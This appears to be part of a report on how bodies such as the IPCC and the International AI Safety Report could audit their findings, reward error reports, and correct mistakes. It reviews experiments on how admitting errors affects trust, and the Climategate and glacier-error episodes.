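If a report has 1,000 statements and five errors, an audit of 100 randomly chosen statements has only a 41% chance of including any of the errors. If the auditors find none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%, which would still allow up to 30 errors in the full report. It would be better to check every statement in the summary, because people rely on it most, and to use a random sample of the chapters to estimate the error rate there.

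Independent auditors are hard to find because the people who know the subject well enough have often helped to write the report. PBL's staff had written for the IPCC, and the agency had housed the support staff of one of the IPCC's working groups. To address this, PBL had the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervise the audit, and it published every public submission with its reply. For the Safety Report, a national academy in a country other than Britain could appoint the auditors and choose the statements to check. AI companies could answer questions about their own documents, but they should not pay for the audit.

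Readers may keep finding errors for years after an audit. PBL recommended that the IPCC open a permanent public website for reporting them, and thought from its own experience that a well-designed one would be manageable. The IPCC instead gives an e-mail address on its *Error Protocol* page. It asks for the chapter, page and line but does not explicitly ask for evidence, although evidence would make claims much quicker to judge.

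Some authors pay readers to report errors. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades offered $2.56 to the first person to report each mistake in his books, and many readers keep the cheques as trophies. Credit may therefore attract careful readers as effectively as money, and an assessment body could use its errata to name the people who found the errors.

Large rewards would attract more weak claims, and somebody has to check them all. If each check takes three hours, the body spends 60 hours per confirmed error when 5% of claims are right, and 7.5 hours when 40% are. A body with a small staff should start with a modest fixed reward for the first report of a factual error, limit how many claims one person can have open at a time, and pay nothing for differences of opinion. It could spend the rest of the money on auditors, who have less reason to exaggerate because they get paid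 whether or not they find anything.

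## What admitting an error does to public trust

Audits and rewards uncover more errors, so an assessment body that uses them will have to admit mistakes more often. Experiments on individual scientists mostly suggest that such admissions don't reduce trust, while an experiment on a news organisation found a small loss. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on an assessment body, or on how people react when experts revise a forecast about AI.

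### Scientists who admit faults

Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, ran two online experiments with German speakers. In the first, 337 people read an interview with a fictitious psychologist, who either volunteered that he now doubted one of his old studies because its methods had weaknesses, or said he had no doubts. On six-point scales, those who read a self-critical version rated his integrity and benevolence 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than other readers did. They rated his expertise and the credibility of his future research about the same.

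Romberg also told readers whether he would adopt reforms such as publishing his data, and his answer mattered much more. Readers rated his integrity and benevolence 1.1 to 1.4 points higher if he promised reforms than if he refused. Whether he promised some reforms or many made little difference.

In this experiment Romberg either criticised his study or denied any doubt, so the results could not show whether the criticism helped him or the denial hurt him. The second experiment added a version in which the researcher gave no opinion of his earlier findings, and it showed that denial damaged his reputation while self-criticism did little to improve it. The 288 participants rated his integrity and benevolence at 5.00 on average when he expressed doubts, 4.79 when he gave no opinion and 4.23 when he called his findings definite. For expertise, the averages were 5.14, 5.10 and 4.56. The differences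 between expressing doubts and giving no opinion were not statistically significant.

Hendriks and colleagues (2016) showed people a science blog in which either the blogger or another expert criticised the blogger's work, according to *Rainer Bromme on trust in science*, a set of notes on a talk. Altenmüller and colleagues report that these readers credited a blogger who admitted an error with more integrity and benevolence but less expertise. They suggest that Romberg avoided this loss of perceived expertise because he attributed his doubts to what he had since learned about methods. The blogger, by contrast, had overstated some results, which may have looked like carelessness that could happen again.

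An assessment body is more like the blogger than Romberg, because it reports other people's research and most of its errors are errors of reporting. It should therefore expect an erratum to do some damage to its reputation for expertise. The results on reform suggest that it could limit the damage by announcing what it has changed to prevent similar errors. In January 2010, by contrast, the IPCC's officers only recommitted the organisation to its existing procedures.

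In the largest of these studies, *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Ebersole, Axt and Nosek asked 4,786 American adults to rate an imaginary Researcher X who had published an interesting result, then to rate X again after various later events. They measured how much the ratings changed using Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

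If a researcher failed to reproduce the original result and published the failure, ratings of their ability rose by 0.26 and ratings of their ethics by 0.44. If the researcher dismissed the failure, these ratings fell by 0.34 and 0.29, respectively. In both cases people became less confident that the original result was true, so they were judging the researcher separately from the result. Results were similar in smaller samples of 428 students and 313 psychology researchers.

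Scientists may expect admitting an error to damage their reputations more than it does. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. Some predicted how colleagues would react if the finding were their own, and others gave their own reaction to a finding that was someone else's. On a five-point scale of damage to reputation, the first group's predictions averaged 2.87 and the second group's reactions averaged 2.24. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage. The gap could also arise because the second group overestimated how fair they would be.

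Scientists who judged someone else rated the damage at 2.09 if that person admitted being wrong and 2.38 if not. Those who imagined themselves in trouble expected admission to make almost no difference (2.85 with it, 2.90 without). An official deciding whether to publish an erratum is also judging their own case, and may not realize that colleagues would think better of them for admitting the error.

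### Trust in the person and trust in the field

Fetterman and a colleague later tested how the public reacts when scientists admit they were wrong. The University of Houston's *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It* describes their five experiments, in which 2,420 Americans read news articles about a scientist whose finding other researchers could not reproduce. People rated a scientist who said "it looks like I was wrong" as more expert, honest and benevolent than one who defended the finding or declined to comment.

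That goodwill was mostly limited to the individual scientist. People who read the admission did not trust science as a whole significantly more or less than the others did. In the last experiment, which had 264 participants, they were less willing to support public funding for science than people who read that nobody had asked the scientist for a response. The effect was small and did not extend to funding for psychology, the scientist's own field, so it may be due to chance. Still, an assessment body should not assume that people who admire its chairman for admitting an error will also think better of its report.

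Research on reforms is also mixed. *Replication Crisis, Reforms, and Public Trust* lists transparency and regulation among the ways to restore trust after many of psychology's findings failed to replicate. But Altenmüller and colleagues cite one earlier study in which openness about data and methods did not change people's trust in psychology, and another in which people trusted the field less after learning about its proposed reforms. Some of those participants may have been surprised that the reforms were not already normal practice.

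How scientists show humility also seems to matter. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, ran five studies with 2,034 participants and found that people trusted scientists more if they saw them as intellectually humble. However, *Trust in scientists hasn't recovered from COVID. Some humility could help* (2024), an article about the research, notes that stressing the limits of methods or results reduced people's trust in the research itself. An assessment consists almost entirely of research findings, so its writers have more to lose from stressing such limits than a scientist giving an interview does.

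### A news organisation that retracts a story

The best evidence on organisations comes from *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 2,862 Americans. Participants saw an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) promoted a false story that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. They also saw a second feed, which contained a retraction by the CBC, a message from an outsider questioning the story, both, or neither.

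The retraction worked very well as a correction. Among people who saw neither message, 63% thought the claim that a Canadian had become an executioner was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the outsider's message and 19% of those who saw only the retraction. The retraction also reduced trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, equivalent to about one person in nine moving down one step, such as from "great deal" to "fair amount". In standard deviations, the retraction improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.91 and reduced trust by 0.12.

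The outsider's message on its own reduced trust by 0.06 points. Among people who saw both messages, trust fell by 0.14 to 0.17 points, so the retraction still reduced trust in the CBC after someone else had raised doubts. But the outsider had only asked questions, while the CBC confirmed that its reporting "fell short of our standards", so trust may have fallen further simply because readers became surer that the story was wrong.

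Trust fell most among people who had already trusted the media most. This is a bad sign for assessment bodies, whose readers in government presumably trust them a good deal. But Freitag and colleagues chose the CBC because few Americans have strong opinions about it, and they suggest that a better-known organisation might lose less trust.

*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) reports two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 participants, in which fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the news. In an earlier Swedish experiment that Freitag and colleagues cite, readers trusted an article no more when it carried a correction, but the error was a minor one about the cost of a water park.

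### Projections that change

Repeatedly revising a forecast may damage trust more than a single error. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on how politicians and the media described scientific models of COVID-19. Playing down a projection's uncertainty could raise short-term support for policies based on it, but if the projection then changed, the gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. Emphasising uncertainty from the start could also reduce trust in some contexts.

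Kreps and Kriner also found that criticism of the science from Democratic politicians reduced trust more than criticism from Republicans did. People may take criticism more seriously when it comes from a side they expect to defend the science. If so, a complaint from one of its advisers might damage trust in an assessment body more than criticism from a hostile blog.

*Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Irish news and social media, found that inconsistent statements by scientists caused immediate frustration. Many articles softened this frustration by explaining that scientific knowledge is provisional. The study did not test whether these articles changed anyone's mind, but its result fits the idea that people accept changes more easily when someone has explained the reasons.

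Experts have to revise the figures in AI assessments far more often than those in most scientific reports. For example, the doubling times that the UN panel cited in July were out of date by November. A reader could take the newer estimate as an admission that the older one was wrong, even if both were sound when published. Separate lists of errors and outdated findings would help readers tell the difference. None of these experimenters showed people a tenth revision of the same number, so nobody knows whether readers get used to revisions or gradually stop believing the experts.

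### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experimenter compared admission with.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenmüller and colleagues, second experiment | 288 German speakers, mostly highly educated | A researcher who has doubts, against one who gives no opinion | No significant difference |
| The same experiment | The same people | A researcher who denies any doubt, against one who gives no opinion | Expertise and integrity both about half a point lower out of six |
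| Ebersole and colleagues | 4,786 American adults | A researcher who publishes a failure to reproduce a result, against the same researcher beforehand | Ability up 0.26 and ethics up 0.44 standard deviations |
| Fetterman and Sassenberg | 145 of the 281 scientists, judging someone else | A scientist who admits being wrong, against one who does not | Damage to reputation 0.3 points lower out of five |
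| Freitag and colleagues | 2,862 American adults | An organisation that retracts a story, against one whose error readers never hear about | Trust down 0.12 standard deviations |

Freitag and colleagues compared people who learned of an error with people who did not. That comparison suits an assessment body that has found a mistake nobody else knows about, but not the IPCC in December 2009, after the BBC had reported the glacier error. The IPCC could then admit the mistake, deny it or say nothing, and Freitag and colleagues did not test a version in which the CBC defended its story. Denial did badly in the studies of scientists that included it.

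The experimenters also asked about different kinds of trust. Freitag and colleagues asked whether the CBC would report the news "fully, accurately, and fairly", which is mainly a question about reliability. Readers who learn that an organisation has published a false story have good reason to rate its reliability a little lower. Character counted for more in the ratings of scientists, and admitting a fault is good evidence of character.

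People may find it easier to credit a person with honesty than an institution. Henderson, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge politicians, including Joe Biden and Donald Trump, in four studies with 736 participants. Even with politicians, people thought better of those who admitted being wrong than of those who refused. An erratum from a secretariat has no obvious person to credit. Signing errata might help, though it could also make volunteers more reluctant to write for the report.

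### Tests of disclosing first

Freitag and colleagues tested whether disclosing an error first, known as stealing thunder, protects trust by placing the CBC's retraction either before or after the outsider's message. Trust fell by 0.17 points when the retraction came first and by 0.14 when it came second. The difference was well within chance, so going first did not protect the CBC. Readers' beliefs did become a little more accurate when the retraction came first.

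The experiment was a weak test for an assessment body's purposes. The two messages appeared in the same feed, so people probably read them about a minute apart or less. In a real scandal, an organisation that waits may spend weeks denying the error while reporters investigate. The experiment suggests that being first by a few seconds has no value in itself, but it can't show what the IPCC lost by waiting 46 days.

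Ebersole and colleagues provide a looser comparison. Researcher X's ethics rating rose by 0.44 after X published an unfavourable result that nobody else had found. When another researcher failed to reproduce X's work and X agreed that the original result might be wrong, the rating rose by more than the 0.28 that X gained from a successful replication. X therefore benefited from conceding even when someone else had raised the problem. X's ratings fell when X criticised the other researcher's work, which is roughly the mistake Pachauri made with Raina.

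### Opinion after Climategate and the glacier error

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares a survey of 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 between 24 December 2009 and 4 January 2010. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by nine percentage points to 74%, and the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

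Only 29% of the public had heard of the climate scientists' stolen e-mails, and about a quarter had followed the story at least a little. Of those who followed it, 53% said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, 43% reported no change and 5% said it had increased their trust. Among those who followed the story, 80% of conservatives lost trust, compared with 9% of liberals.

About 13% of all Americans (53% of a quarter) said that the e-mails had reduced their trust. That is more than the nine-point fall in the share of the public who trust scientists, but the e-mails didn't necessarily cause all of the fall. Many of these people probably distrusted climate scientists already, and someone who moves from "somewhat distrust" to "strongly distrust" does not change that share.

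Leiserowitz and colleagues discuss several other possible causes. Unemployment had risen sharply, newspapers and television had covered the climate less for most of 2009, and December was unusually cold and snowy. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher, thought the e-mails had affected opinion very little. Big Think quotes him as saying that cooler temperatures and fewer storms had persuaded some people who did not trust climate scientists.

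The survey provides almost no evidence about the effect of the glacier error, because its questions about the scandal mentioned only the e-mails and it ended 13 days before *The Sunday Times* published its article and 16 days before the IPCC admitted a problem. According to DeSmog, a website that opposes climate scepticism, Leiserowitz nevertheless mentioned "Glaciergate" as well as Climategate when he explained the results. He may still have been right that the error did damage.

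By May 2011, 76% of Americans trusted scientists on global warming, two points more than just before the glacier story broke widely. The affair therefore doesn't seem to have caused a large and lasting fall in trust. It could still have caused a small fall, hidden by a recovery from the e-mail scandal. The survey question was also about scientists in general, not the IPCC, which made the error. In Britain, YouGov found in 2012 and 2013 that people still trusted climate academics and other scientists more than any other group to tell the truth about climate change.

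### How long people paid attention

Anderegg and Goldsmith (2014) found that Google searches for "global warming hoax" rose sharply around both the e-mail scandal and the glacier error, then fell back. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* describes both rises as brief spikes. The effects lasted a few months at most. Searches about climate change had been declining since 2007, and Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) says the decline did not seem tied to any particular bad publicity.

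Searches measure curiosity better than they measure trust. Someone who decided in January 2010 that the IPCC was unreliable had no reason to keep searching for "global warming hoax". The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Americans losing interest in global warming?* also points out that the decline in searches seems to conflict with polls about what worries people.

Hostile critics stayed interested in Climategate much longer than the public did. Lewandowsky (2014), in *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest*, compared searches with activity on climate-sceptic blogs. He contrasted the public's brief interest with the blogs' "continued and growing fascination", according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014). An assessment body that looked only at what critics wrote would greatly overestimate how well the public remembered its mistake.

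The glacier error and the e-mail scandal reached the public about two months apart, so search data can partly separate their effects, but it can't separate the effect of the error from that of the IPCC's response. The *Sunday Times* article, the vice-chairman's admission and the officers' statement all came within four days. A person who lost trust that week might have been reacting to the false date, Pachauri's earlier attacks, the vague statement or the newspaper's account of all three. To separate these, researchers would have had to show different people different responses to the same error, and nobody seems to have done that.

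### Whose trust an AI assessment needs

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports are written mainly for governments, but none of these studies sampled government officials. The participants were American adults recruited online, German speakers who were mostly well educated, and scientists who were mostly psychologists. Unlike these participants, officials have advisers who can check a claim, and they must deal with the same assessment body again the next year.

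After the glacier error, governments demanded better checking but did not abandon the IPCC, which is some evidence that they still trusted it. However, governments have diplomatic reasons to stay in an organisation they no longer fully believe, so their continued membership is weak evidence of how much weight ministers gave to the next report.

Testing officials directly would be difficult. An experiment would need about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of trust as small as the one Freitag and colleagues found. With 100 officials in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. This smaller experiment would still be worth running because it could show whether a vague or defensive response seriously damages trust.

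Researchers' reactions also matter because assessment bodies need researchers as authors, reviewers and critics. They are the only professional group in these studies, and they thought better of colleagues who admitted they were wrong, which is encouraging. However, Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited people who had agreed to take a survey about replication, and who may care more than most about correcting mistakes.

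The public will probably never hear of most errata. More than half of Americans had not heard of Climategate after it had been in the mainstream news for a month, and a correction to an AI report would get far less coverage. Public trust would matter mainly in a major scandal, when politicians might feel pressure to ignore a report or stop funding it.

Admitting an error is unlikely to win over hostile critics. Some will quote an erratum as proof that the whole report is unreliable, and they would say much the same if the body refused to publish one. But a clear erratum lets undecided people in their audience compare the critics' account of the error with the body's own.

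### Correcting an error when it costs trust

An assessment body probably loses a little trust when it reveals an error that nobody else has found. Suppose that admitting such an error lowers trust by 0.12 standard deviations, the figure from the CBC experiment. Suppose also that hiding it lowers trust only if someone exposes it, and then by 0.34, which is how far ratings of ability fell when Researcher X dismissed a failed replication. Hiding the error would then preserve more trust, on average, if the chance of exposure is below about 35% (0.12 divided by 0.34).

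The two effects were measured on different scales and for different kinds of target, so the 35% is very rough. But a serious error in a report that governments, companies and critics all read is quite likely to come out, while a wrong number in an obscure table may never come out. A body that cared only about its reputation would therefore correct the serious error and hide the obscure one.

A more serious argument for silence is that a correction could also make readers doubt true statements. The CBC's retraction reduced belief in one false claim by 44 percentage points. A long report might contain 995 true statements and five false ones. If a correction made readers just 0.05 percentage points less likely to believe each true statement, the total loss would be about 50 points. By this measure, readers would have slightly less accurate beliefs overall, even though the correction had worked.

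The count gives every statement equal weight, but a false claim that a safeguard against biological misuse works could matter more than hundreds of background facts. The count also treats all lost confidence as harmful. A reader who thought the report contained no errors was overconfident, and learning about one should make that reader slightly more careful with the rest.

Hiding errors protects a body's reputation only if readers don't know that it hides them. Officials who knew could learn nothing from a short list of errata and would have to check every important statement themselves, so the body would lose the trust it was trying to protect. Governments also set up these bodies to find out what the evidence shows. Letting governments rely on a statement that its writers know to be false takes advantage of their trust, even if they never find out.

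An assessment body should correct errors even when it expects to lose some trust, but it does not have to publicise them all equally. Occasionally it may have to leave out part of the explanation, for example if the details of why a safeguard fails would help someone defeat it. It could then withdraw the claim, say it was wrong, and give the technical reasons privately to the governments that need them.
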